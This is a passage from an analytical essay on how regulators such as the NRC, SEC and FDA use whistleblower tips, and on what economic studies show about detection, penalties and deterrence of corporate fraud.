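A higher rate is not always better either. Suppose 22 of 100 concerns are true, and staff examine only the 20 that look most convincing. If 12 of those turn out to be true, the rate rises from 22 to 60 percent, but the agency misses ten real problems.

The latest rates are also provisional, because the NRC hadn't finished with all the 2024 cases. The rate for reactors fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in 2024, and the rate for materials fell from 56 to 39 percent. NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* lists about 80 allegations about operating reactors that were still open in June 2026. Its *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* shows that by then the agency had confirmed and acted on roughly 130 of the reactor allegations it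 had received since January 2022. The action might be a violation notice or an order, and one action can settle several allegations about the same matter.

### Companies that report their own staff

Many of the reports in the NRC's figures don't come from whistleblowers. License holders submitted 48 percent of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024, typically to tell the NRC that they were investigating an employee or a manager. NRC inspectors raised some of the others.

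The NRC's figures are good evidence that nuclear companies find and disclose some misconduct, but weaker evidence about misleading submissions. A company can show that its controls work by reporting a technician who signed off on a check he never made. It has much less reason to report a vice president who approved a misleading safety analysis, and the figures don't show how senior the accused people were.

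The company reports also affect the trend, so the 25 percent fall in wrongdoing concerns in 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that workers reported less. The companies' own reports fell by 33 percent. If the two figures count the same kind of report, then for every 100 wrongdoing concerns in 2023, about 54 came from companies. On the same scale, the 2024 total was 75, with about 36 from companies. Companies would therefore account for roughly 70 percent of the decline.

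By contrast, the NRC's Office of Investigations opened 90 cases in fiscal 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, and closed 98, Morgan Lewis reports.

### The cluster at Saint Lucie

The NRC also tracks how many reports come from each plant. It counts reports from current and former employees and contractors, as well as anonymous reports, which it assumes come from people who work there. It compares each plant's count with the median, which was three in 2024. The NRC looks more closely at a site with two reactors if its count is more than three times the median, which in 2024 meant more than nine reports.

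The Saint Lucie plant in Florida passed that threshold. The NRC's updated table lists 4 allegations from people on site in 2023 and 21 in 2024. The average from 2020 to 2023 was 3.5 a year. If workers had kept reporting independently at that rate, the chance of 21 or more reports in a year would have been less than one in a billion.

So the reports were almost certainly connected, but their number alone can't show how. The cause could have been a bad manager, a round of layoffs, one angry person who wrote many times, or an early report that encouraged others to speak. The content of the reports narrowed the possibilities. Ten of the concerns were that managers discouraged people from raising problems, and most of the plant's concerns came from the operations department. The NRC then conducted interviews there and confirmed a chilled work environment.

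NRC inspectors could easily have missed the problem. In an inspection that ended in June 2024, they also interviewed 12 people from the engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection departments, who felt free to raise concerns. The company's own employee concerns program had received no retaliation complaints, although the NRC received six that year. The agency knew from the reports which department to ask about, much as the FDA can learn from a nurse's tip which trial site to visit.

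A cluster of reports can also be a false alarm. Quad Cities, a plant in Illinois, was the only other site to cross the threshold, with 11 reports in 2024, up from 3 in 2023. The NRC interviewed 179 people and judged that the environment for raising concerns was adequate.

Reports from Saint Lucie fell to three in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026. In March 2025 inspectors spoke to 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new problems with the safety culture. Conditions may well have improved, but the drop in reports is poor evidence that they did. Reports from Quad Cities also fell back to three in 2025, though the NRC had found nothing there to fix. Some of the people who complained at Saint Lucie may have left or given up.

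The number of allegations also depends on how many people work at a site. At Vogtle in Georgia, where the owner was building two new reactors, people on site made 29 allegations about the new units in 2022. They made nine in 2023 and four in 2025, after construction had ended and most of the builders had left. At Palisades in Michigan, allegations rose from one in 2022 to eight in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026. Its owner has been working to restart the plant after its 2022 shutdown, which takes many contractors, so the larger workforce could explain the rise. Palisades could also have problems like those at Saint Lucie. Five allegations about the plant were still open in June.

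Low counts are even harder to interpret. People on site at Seabrook in New Hampshire made only two allegations from January 2022 to September 2026. Perhaps the plant is well run and managers fix problems when workers raise them, or perhaps the workers are afraid. Suppose ten people at one plant know of a problem and 30 percent of them go to the NRC, while at another plant 60 people know of one and 5 percent go:

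10 × 0.30 = 3

60 × 0.05 = 3

The NRC would record three reports from each, although the second plant has six times as many worried workers.

Fear can raise or lower the number of reports the NRC receives. At Saint Lucie, operators who didn't trust their managers seem to have gone to the NRC instead, which raised the number. Workers who also fear that the NRC will expose them may tell nobody, which lowers it. To tell a healthy plant from one where workers are afraid to report problems, the agency has to talk to people who haven't reported anything, as it did in Saint Lucie's operations department.

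### What 27,000 tips contain

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. About 12,000 of them came from two people, the SEC notes in its annual report. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before, when the total was nearly 25,000, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. Without them, the approximate totals are

Fiscal 2024: 25,000 − 14,000 = 11,000

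Fiscal 2025: 27,000 − 12,000 = 15,000

Tips from everyone else therefore rose by about 36 percent, while the published total rose by 8 percent. The SEC's wider count of tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds also reached a record that year, rising nearly 19 percent to 53,753 (Orrick, 2026).

The two repeat filers do much more damage to the program's statistics than to its work, where they are probably more of a nuisance than a threat. If an official needed five minutes to set aside each of their tips, 12,000 tips would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person.

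Only 11 percent of the tips, roughly 3,000, concerned corporate disclosures and financials, the category closest to a misleading submission. The larger categories were market manipulation, at 28 percent, and offering fraud, in which somebody sells an investment on false terms, at 27 percent. Investors can often spot these from outside, as victims or as traders watching prices. The tipsters chose the categories themselves, and the SEC doesn't say how the two repeat filers classified their 12,000 tips. If none of those was about disclosures, disclosures would account for 20 percent of everyone else's tips.

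Nobody outside the agency can tell how many of the 3,000 were right, or how many came from employees. The SEC used to disclose how many award winners were insiders and how many were outsiders. Its fiscal 2022 report was the first to leave this out, according to University of Kansas School of Law's *'Transparency for Thee, Not for Me'*, an article about research by Alexander Platt, a law professor there. Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, called the report the least transparent in the agency's history. He accepts that the SEC has to protect individual whistleblowers. But a yearly total of insiders would be very unlikely to identify anyone, and it is the number a reader would most want to judge whether awards bring out what companies hide.

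### Awards since 2023

The awards are easier to count.

| Fiscal year | People given awards | Total awarded | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | Nearly $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | More than $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | More than $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | More than $158 million | $2.4 million |

*Is the SEC Hiding in Plain Sight?* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) gives the 2023 figures, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) gives those for 2024. The SEC released its 2026 totals on November 16, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, which Smoak (2026) wrote for a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

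A few very large awards distort the averages. The largest in the program's history, $279 million, went in 2023 to a whistleblower in a case about the telecommunications company Ericsson, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Alexander Platt on the Whistleblower Industrial Complex*. Without it, the 2023 average would be about $4.8 million. In 2024 two people shared about $98 million, and the average for the others was about $3.5 million. Without these awards, the fall to 2025 is smaller than in the totals, but still steep.

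Award totals are also a poor measure of the SEC program's activity in a given year, because whistleblowers can't claim an award until the case has ended. Payments then lag behind the awards. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded about $60 million but paid out $170 million, so at least $110 million of the payments were for awards from earlier years.

Whistleblower advocates see the decline as a change of policy. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* calculates that about 15.6 percent of final decisions in 2025 granted an award, down from 34.5 percent in 2024, and warns that people will stop reporting. The SEC denied awards to 275 people that year. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, it denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

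The denial figures are weaker evidence than they look. Some claims come from people whose tips had nothing to do with the case, and the SEC barred five people for frivolous claims in fiscal 2025. It also used a faster procedure for 198 claims that year. If it was clearing out old, hopeless claims, its denial rate would rise even if people with good tips did as well as before. The SEC doesn't publish enough about the people it turns down to show whether this happened. A bad quarter isn't very informative either, since the SEC went on to give awards to 65 people in fiscal 2026.

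Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, made a stronger complaint in August, that most of the money had gone to a few people. By then the SEC had awarded $88 million to 25 people whose amounts it disclosed. Three people had received nearly 90 percent of it, while 14 got less than $500,000 each. An engineer on $200,000 a year who won $500,000 and paid a lawyer 40 percent of it would keep 18 months' salary before tax, which isn't much for someone who may never work in the field again. The "historic low" in the headline comes from comparing a median for 2026 with averages for earlier years. The 2026 average was about $3.5 million, well above the 2025 figure.

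Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that "large awards are the key to incentivizing high-level executive whistleblowers." This is plausible because executives have the most to lose, but the award totals can't show whether it is true. Other lawyers in the field are less gloomy. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, who now represents whistleblowers, saw reason for "cautious optimism" in the 2025 results, according to Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). Smoak still strongly supports the program, despite thinking the SEC has become stingier.

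The sanctions that will pay for future awards are a better reason to worry. The SEC (2026) announced that it had obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, of which a court treated $235 million as already satisfied in another case. That leaves $860 million. The comparable figure for 2025 was about $2.7 billion. If the SEC collected every dollar of the $860 million and a whistleblower earned the maximum share in every case, the awards would come to

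0.30 × $860 million = $258 million

That figure is less than half the 2023 total, although related cases brought by other agencies could raise it. SEC chairman Paul Atkins says financial remedies aren't the most telling measure of enforcement. He may be right as far as investors are concerned, but whistleblowers' awards depend on those remedies.

### The lawyers who help choose the tips

Platt's main criticism of the program concerns who wins. Using records he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, he studied every successful whistleblower at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which runs a similar program, through 2020. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022) is his summary of the results:

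- People with lawyers won twice as many SEC awards as people without, and five times as much money.
- The clients of a single law firm received a fifth of all SEC award money.
- About a quarter of the money went to clients of lawyers who used to work at the SEC.

Platt concludes that the SEC has in effect handed the job of sorting tips to private lawyers. According to *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, the published version of the study, the SEC received an average of 49 whistleblower tips per workday in 2021. The fiscal 2025 average works out to about 60, even excluding tips from the two repeat filers. A lawyer who has won before can present a tip in the form investigators want and may know whom to call.

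Platt objects to the cost and secrecy of relying on private lawyers. They typically take 30 to 40 percent of an award plus expenses, and he estimates that they and other intermediaries may have received $300 million through 2020. He argues that the SEC could have used that money to roughly quadruple the staff who sort tips. The fees also reduce what a whistleblower can expect to keep, which weakens the incentive Congress meant to create. Unlike the SEC, which has to explain why it denies an award, lawyers don't have to explain why they turn down a client.

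Whistleblower Network News obtained the same records and disputed that a few insiders had captured the program. It counted 64 law firms with winning clients and found that over 80 percent of those firms had never employed a former SEC lawyer. It also found that 54 winners had no lawyer. The outlet shares Kohn's position, and he represented it in getting the records. It therefore has a side in the argument, but its numbers are useful.

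The two sets of numbers fit together quite well. According to the Network, 12 of the 64 firms, or 19 percent, had employed former SEC staff. Platt found that about 25 percent of the money went to clients of former SEC lawyers. The two measures aren't identical, but the former officials' clients did only a little better here than their share of firms would predict, which is weak evidence of favoritism. It is more striking that a fifth of the money went through one firm. One or two huge awards could produce that figure, though Platt also found that clients of lawyers who had won before received much higher median awards than clients of first-timers.

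Neither side knows how many unsuccessful tips came from people with lawyers. Suppose the SEC received 10,000 tips and gave 90 awards, 60 of them to people with lawyers. If 1,000 of the tips came through lawyers, 6 percent of those succeeded, compared with 0.3 percent of the rest. If 6,700 did, about 0.9 percent of each group succeeded.

Even if tips filed through lawyers succeeded far more often than others, that wouldn't prove that the lawyers made the difference, because they choose the cases that look strongest, and those would probably do better anyway. Lawyers may turn away an employee who knows that a company left inconvenient results out of a filing, because such a case can be technical and slow to prove.

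Platt's proposed remedies don't depend on whether there was favoritism. The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Private Lawyers’ Role in Whistleblower Programs* (2024) lists several, including a cap on lawyers' fees, a rule that lawyers disclose their fees, and advice from the SEC to every tipster about which documents tend to accompany successful tips. The advice would cost little and would most help people no lawyer wants to represent. A fee cap is riskier, because lawyers might refuse even more smaller cases.

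### Complaints the FDA didn't read in time

The FDA's public inspection database gives the date, subject and result of each inspection, but not whether a tip prompted it. The agency doesn't publish the total number of its for-cause inspections or how many of them confirmed a tip. The closest figure is GAO's count of referrals about clinical research, which come mostly from ethics boards.

In February 2021 the Labor Department passed the FDA a complaint from an employee at Abbott's infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found in a 2024 audit that the FDA took more than 15 months to address it. FDA inspectors made a routine visit to the plant in September 2021, presumably without knowing about the complaint.

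The following month a former employee sent the agency a 34-page document alleging that staff at the plant had falsified records, released formula without proper testing and hidden information from FDA inspectors in 2019. The FDA interviewed the former employee in December and began a for-cause inspection on January 31, 2022, 102 days after it received the document. Inspectors found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill infants, in the plant. In February Abbott recalled several products and stopped production, which turned a tight supply of formula into a national shortage.

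The bacteria don't prove that anyone falsified records. Abbott said it had dismissed the former employee for serious violations of food safety policy. Genetic tests found no match between the bacteria in the plant and samples from two sick infants, the only ones with samples available. But the allegations were specific and the product was food for babies, so both complaints deserved a prompt visit whether or not they turned out to be true.

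The inspector general blamed inadequate complaint-handling policies and recommended that the FDA set deadlines for starting urgent inspections. Publishing a list of unresolved complaints would help too. The NRC publishes a table of open allegations that shows how many remain at each plant and the year they arrived, so outsiders can see when one has been waiting for more than a year. People outside the FDA had no similar way to notice the complaint from February 2021.

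## Statistical studies of detection, penalties and deterrence

Economists have tried to estimate what agencies would have found without whistleblowers, which the agencies' own records can't show. They compare companies, lawsuits or kinds of medical care that differ in what a whistleblower could gain, or in whether one came forward. Nearly all of their evidence concerns money and accounts, so it applies directly to the SEC's program and to qui tam suits, but only by analogy to a reactor's safety analysis or a drug trial.

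### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, final version 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who first exposed each large fraud at a US company between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits. Lawyers file these suits almost automatically after a share price drops sharply, so the list should miss few big frauds, but it includes many weak claims. The economists kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 cases of alleged fraud, which remain allegations because companies almost always settle without admitting anything. The economists then read roughly 800 news articles per case.

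In 64 of the cases, the company's own managers or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
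| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| The SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |

One of the 26 employees was George Galatis, the Millstone engineer, whose complaints about refueling also turned out to matter to investors.

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but no group dominated. The SEC and the auditors, whose job includes checking the accounts, together exposed about one case in six. Auditors had a good reason to keep quiet, since half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15 percent of auditors when other outsiders exposed it.

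The employees' share is probably too low. Dyck and colleagues credited whoever first set off the public scandal, so in the Enron case they credited a regional edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter or regulator, the reporter or regulator would get the credit in the table.

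In the study's best-known comparison, employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds (41 percent) in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can often bring qui tam suits. In all other industries, they exposed 19 of 135 (14 percent). A gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries.

Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so the economists checked two other explanations for the gap. Employees in regulated industries might feel more responsible for the public, and employees in companies with fewer layers of management might see more of what executives do. The gap remained after the economists controlled for both.

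The health care result still rests on only 17 cases. Employees exposed seven of them, and the paper's list of employee whistleblowers shows qui tam suits in about four of those seven. One man, Donald McLendon, appears in connection with two companies. Without the four qui tam cases, employees would have exposed 3 of 13 frauds, or 23 percent, which isn't far from the rate elsewhere. That is what one would expect if money made the difference, but the result also depends on a handful of people. In another of the seven cases, the whistleblower, Weston Smith of HealthSouth, apparently came forward to limit his own legal liability, and he received a 27-month sentence.

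Dyck and colleagues also found that shareholder suits ended in dismissal or a small settlement less often in health care than elsewhere, and they took this as evidence that rewards don't produce frivolous accusations. But shareholders can't win a qui tam award by suing over a share price, so a count of failed qui tam suits would be a better test.

Legal protection for whistleblowers had no visible effect. Employees exposed 21 of 114 frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and 5 of 38 afterward. At the earlier rate, employees would have exposed about seven of the 38, so the drop to five could easily be chance. The share exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period, a much clearer change. The then-recent collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal may have frightened auditors more than any statute did.

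### How much fraud nobody finds

A list of exposed frauds, like a collection of famous cases, leaves out the frauds that were never detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected.

When Arthur Andersen collapsed, about a fifth of large US companies had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had every reason to look hard at the books they had inherited, and so did journalists and short sellers hoping to find the next Enron. The economists looked only at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when nobody could have expected this attention. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud at the same rate as other companies, and if the extra attention exposed all of it, then

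share of fraud normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

For example, if 1 percent of other companies and 3 percent of Andersen's former clients were found to have committed fraud, that would imply that one fraud in three normally comes to light. The study's best estimate is also one in three, with a range of 24 to 45 percent. The economists also calculated that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

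Both assumptions are open to question. Given Andersen's reputation, its clients may have committed more fraud than other companies, but they looked no worse on any of eight measures of misreporting from 1998 to 2000. The extra attention almost certainly didn't expose all their frauds, because even eager auditors miss things. The detection rate would be 40 percent instead of 33 if Andersen's clients had committed 20 percent more fraud than other companies, and about 26 percent if the extra attention had exposed only 80 percent of their frauds.

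The estimate also depends on what counts as fraud. It is 29 percent for securities fraud that auditors uncovered, 52 percent for misconduct that led to an SEC accounting enforcement release, and 47 percent for a broad set of securities fraud lawsuits, which includes matters such as hidden price-fixing.

The two studies together give a rough idea of how much employees contribute. They exposed 26 of the 216 frauds in the first study, or 12 percent. If those 216 were a third of all the frauds that existed, employees exposed

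0.12 × 0.33 ≈ 4 percent

This happens to match the invented example of a detection chain in which an agency acts on 4 percent of flaws. The real figure could be much higher, because the estimate leaves out employees who tipped off somebody else or supplied evidence after an investigation began, and it covers a period before the SEC paid awards for tips about accounting fraud. The real figure could also be lower, since the Andersen estimate is meant as an upper limit on detection.

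### Heavier penalties or worse cases

Whistleblowers can also help after a case has started, by naming witnesses or explaining documents. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) studied SEC and Justice Department actions over misleading financial reports since 2002. It identified the cases involving whistleblowers partly from 934 allegations of financial misconduct in employees' complaints to OSHA. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and their staff paid larger penalties, guilty executives went to prison for longer, and officials began proceedings sooner.

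*The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), an early version of the 2018 study, covered a longer period. Its sample was 1,133 enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. After allowing for differences between the cases, the researchers estimated that a whistleblower added $77 million to the company's penalties, $39 million to its employees' penalties and nearly 22 months to prison sentences. They also found that enforcement took about ten months longer when a whistleblower was involved. This needn't conflict with the 2018 result, because a case can start sooner and still take longer to finish.

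The difficulty with all of these figures is selection. Employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavy penalties anyway. Suppose there are 50 large frauds, each with a $200 million penalty, and 50 small ones, each with a $20 million penalty. Whistleblowers report 40 percent of the large frauds and 10 percent of the small ones, and their reports don't change any penalty. The average penalty with a whistleblower is

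(20 × $200 million + 5 × $20 million) ÷ 25 = $164 million

and the average without one is

(30 × $200 million + 45 × $20 million) ÷ 75 = $92 million

Whistleblowers would seem to add $72 million to each case although they added nothing.

Whistleblowers may turn up in worse cases, so Call and colleagues adjusted for how far the share price fell when the news came out, how long the violation lasted, how many top executives were involved and whether the company cooperated. Penalties averaged about $208 million in cases with a whistleblower and $50 million in the rest. The researchers attributed $116 million of the $208 million to the whistleblower. The remaining $92 million is nearly twice the average for other cases, so by their estimate whistleblowers did turn up in worse cases.

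The adjustments may not have gone far enough. A manager's brazen emails, for example, might drive an employee to the SEC and also persuade a judge to impose a long sentence, but the data don't record brazenness. The researchers also tried a second method, which gives more weight to cases resembling those in the other group. With it, they attributed 27.5 percent of all penalties to whistleblowers, up from 21 percent with the first method. But the second method can match cases only on factors the researchers measured, so the agreement between the methods doesn't rule out the possibility that unmeasured factors, such as brazenness, affected both estimates.

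Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010) found in *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* that companies targeted by whistleblowers also differ from others before anyone reports them. The targeted companies' shares fell by an average of 2.8 percent, relative to the market, in the five days around the news of an allegation. The drop was 7.3 percent for allegations that managers had manipulated earnings. Investors evidently thought these allegations contained new information.

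The study of penalties could also understate what whistleblowers do. It compares only cases that reached enforcement, so it does not measure the effect of tips without which there would have been no case. It also leaves out tips that did not lead to enforcement. The association with heavier penalties is believable, but these omissions make the dollar figures a poor guide to what a regulator would gain from one more tip.

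### Whether bigger rewards bring better cases

To test whether financial rewards lead people to report fraud, researchers need rewards that change for reasons unrelated to how much fraud there is. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses appeals court decisions that raised the financial incentive to bring a qui tam suit. A US appeals court's ruling binds only the trial courts in its own region, so suits elsewhere serve as a comparison. The data cover more than 5,000 suits, beginning in 1994.

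Whistleblowers filed more suits when the incentive rose. That alone wouldn't be good news, since a larger prize can also attract people with weak claims. But the Justice Department also joined a larger percentage of the suits, and a larger percentage settled. Suppose the department normally joins 25 of every 100 suits, and a bigger reward brings in 20 more. If all 20 are worthless, its rate falls to

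25 ÷ 120 ≈ 21 percent

The rate can rise only if more than five of the new suits are worth joining or the other suits have improved, perhaps because lawyers put more work into them. Either change would be useful to the government.

This is the most direct evidence that rewards lead people to disclose information, though a settlement doesn't prove that an allegation was true. If a ruling also made suits easier to win, companies might settle more of them even if the quality of the evidence hadn't changed. Investigations also took longer, possibly because the cases were more serious or because the same investigators had more suits to handle.

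An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), seems less favorable. It found that only 30 percent of suits settled and that only half of the whistleblowers had first reported inside the company. Both figures raise the worry that the money attracts opportunists. But larger rewards could still improve the quality of suits even if the overall success rate is low. And going straight to the government was probably sensible for the employees who skipped internal reporting, because they tended to work at companies with weaker governance, which were less likely to investigate a complaint and more likely to retaliate.

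### Whether the threat of a report changes the accounts

Deterrence is harder to measure than detection because frauds that never happen can't be counted. A drop in tips isn't good evidence of deterrence, for the same reasons as at Saint Lucie.

The SEC's award program is also hard to study because it applied to every public company at nearly the same time, as Berger and Lee explain in a summary of their work. There was no obvious group of companies without the program to compare with. If accounts improved after 2011, the cause might have been the awards, another part of the Dodd-Frank Act or the recovery from the financial crisis.

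*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses state law to compare companies that already faced paid whistleblowers before the SEC program began with companies that first faced them in 2011. Under some states' False Claims Acts, an employee who exposed accounting fraud at a company could already win money from the state if the state's pension fund owned shares in that company.

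The method, called difference-in-differences, is to measure how much each group changed and subtract one change from the other. The table uses invented numbers for the risk of fraud, where 1.00 is average.

| | Before 2011 | After 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowers | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Companies already exposed | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.15 |

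The first group improved by 0.25, while the second, which already had paid whistleblowers, improved by 0.10. The researcher assumes the first group would have improved by 0.10 without the program and attributes the other 0.15 to the program. The two groups can start at different levels, as long as they would have changed by the same amount without the program. Nobody can observe that directly, but a researcher can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

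Berger and Lee measured risk with the F-score, which compares a company's accounts with those of companies that the SEC has accused of misreporting. Their main result, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, was that F-scores fell by up to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies, more than at the others.

The comparison is a good one, and it may understate the effect, because the SEC program gave employees at the already exposed companies a second way to win money, and their managers may have become more careful too. But the groups could have diverged for other reasons. State pension funds don't pick their shares at random, and the years before the program included the worst of the financial crisis, which hurt some kinds of companies much more than others.

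A bigger problem is that a high F-score is only a warning sign of fraud. In Dyck and colleagues' study of Andersen, among large companies with other auditors from 1998 to 2000, 41 percent had a score above 1.4, the level they cite as a strong sign of manipulation. The SEC issued an accounting enforcement release about fewer than 5 percent of them. Even if the SEC missed half of the guilty companies, most companies with high scores weren't guilty of the kind of misreporting those releases cover. A drop of 22 percent may therefore mean that companies gave up some aggressive but legal accounting, which is welcome but doesn't amount to 22 percent less fraud.

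Two other studies found similar effects. In an earlier dissertation, Lee studied state False Claims Acts adopted between 1987 and 2010 and found that exposure to one of these laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent. Because states adopted the laws in different years, a single event such as a financial crisis is less likely to explain the result. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) summarizes a study by the accounting researchers Wiedman and Zhu, who found less aggressive reporting after the SEC program began. They measured accruals, the parts of reported profit that don't yet correspond to cash. Accruals depend on managers' estimates, so like the F-score they show how aggressively managers apply the rules, not whether they broke them.

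### Companies after an accusation

Whistleblowing may also change how the accused company behaves. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared companies whose employees had made allegations with similar companies whose employees hadn't. Financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell significantly at the accused companies, and the declines lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation.

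Wilde's sample covered 317 public companies, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. He identified them from retaliation complaints that employees filed with OSHA between 2003 and 2010, so he couldn't include cases in which employees reported a problem without facing retaliation, or faced it and never complained. POGO noted that his results seem to contradict earlier research.

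Selection is again the main worry. Employees probably complain when a company's accounting is at its most aggressive, and it tends to become less aggressive after that even if nobody complains. A company that used aggressive accounting to get through one bad year might report more cautiously the next year because business had improved. Comparing it with a similar company helps only if that company was having an equally bad year. The improvement lasted for years, which is some evidence against this explanation, since the effect of one bad year on the comparison should fade.

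Even if the accusation did cause the change, the study can't show how. Deterrence is one possibility, since a manager might have cleaned up the accounts out of fear that the next employee would go to the SEC. But OSHA has to pass allegations of financial misconduct to the SEC, so the manager might also have been responding to questions from investigators, which would be ordinary enforcement. A regulator that wanted to repeat the result would need to know which it was.

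### Medicare spending after a lawsuit

The largest estimate of deterrence comes from Medicare, where researchers can see what the government paid for each kind of care. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied several successful qui tam suits that produced $1.9 billion in settlements. He estimated that the suits saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by discouraging further fraud, or about $10 for every dollar of settlement. If the whistleblowers received the usual 15 to 25 percent, their awards totaled between $285 million and $475 million, and the savings were at least about 40 times as large.

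Leder-Luis's poster version, *Can Whistleblowers Root out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, covers four cases. One concerned outlier payments, the extra money Medicare pays hospitals for unusually expensive patients. The others concerned Botox, unnecessary hospital admissions, and kyphoplasty, a spinal procedure.

Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent without each suit using a synthetic control, a method related to difference-in-differences that blends several comparisons when no single one matches well. Suppose spending on the disputed treatment was growing by 10 percent a year before the suit, while spending on two ordinary treatments was growing by 5 and 15 percent. An equal mix of the two would have grown at roughly the same rate as the disputed treatment. If spending on the disputed treatment then falls after the suit while the mix keeps growing, the gap between them is the estimated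 saving.

This is stronger evidence than an F-score, because the outcome is money the government paid. The dataset was also very large. An earlier version, *Whistleblowers, The False Claims Act, and the Behavior of Healthcare Providers* (Leder-Luis, 2019), used all claims from 1999 to 2016 in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service.

But lower spending isn't always a benefit, because a hospital that fears a lawsuit may also stop giving a treatment to patients who need it. Leder-Luis checked this for the spinal surgery and found that patients' health improved modestly after the suit. In that case, at least, the government seems to have stopped paying for care that patients were better off without.

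The more serious limit is that he chose successful suits. A large win over a common treatment would be expected to produce the biggest savings, so the 10-to-1 ratio shouldn't be applied to qui tam suits in general. Many other suits fail, and the government and the accused companies still spend time and money on them, although $19 billion would pay for a great many failed suits.

The estimate also depends on hospitals sharing Medicare billing practices. When one hospital pays a large settlement over a practice, every other hospital that bills the same way can see that the case applies to it. Other regulators lack this advantage, because a company that left a bad result out of a safety analysis may be the only one with that flaw.

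### Hotlines inside the company

Most whistleblower reports stay inside the company. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained nearly two million internal reports from a firm that runs hotlines for more than 1,000 public companies in the United States. According to FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*, which draws on an interview with Welch, companies whose employees used the hotline more had fewer significant lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Whistleblowers also reported these companies to outside authorities less often.

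Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a large number of reports may mean that managers want to hear about problems early, rather than that the company has more problems. In an article for the hotline company NAVEX Global (2018), they write that compliance officers told them many executives set a goal of zero reports, which is easy to reach if employees don't know that the hotline exists or don't dare to use it. The NRC has the same trouble interpreting a very low number of allegations from a nuclear plant.

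That argument seems right, but the study doesn't establish that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A well-run company may both encourage employees to speak and treat them well enough that they seldom sue. The heavier users of hotlines were also older and more profitable than other companies, which suggests they differed in many ways. The researchers can adjust for age and profit, but a chief executive's honesty is harder to measure. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it benefits from the finding. That is no reason to reject its data, which nobody else could have supplied, but other researchers can't easily check them.

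The drop in outside reports could be good or bad for a regulator. If managers fix the problems employees tell them about, there is less to report outside. But managers can also learn of a damaging fact through a hotline before the regulator does, and persuade the employee that they have dealt with it. In the earlier example, where the engineer's manager already knew about the wrong value, another internal report would help only if it reached somebody willing to correct the filing. The hotline data cover theft and harassment as well as financial manipulation, and a company could handle the first two well while suppressing reports of the third.

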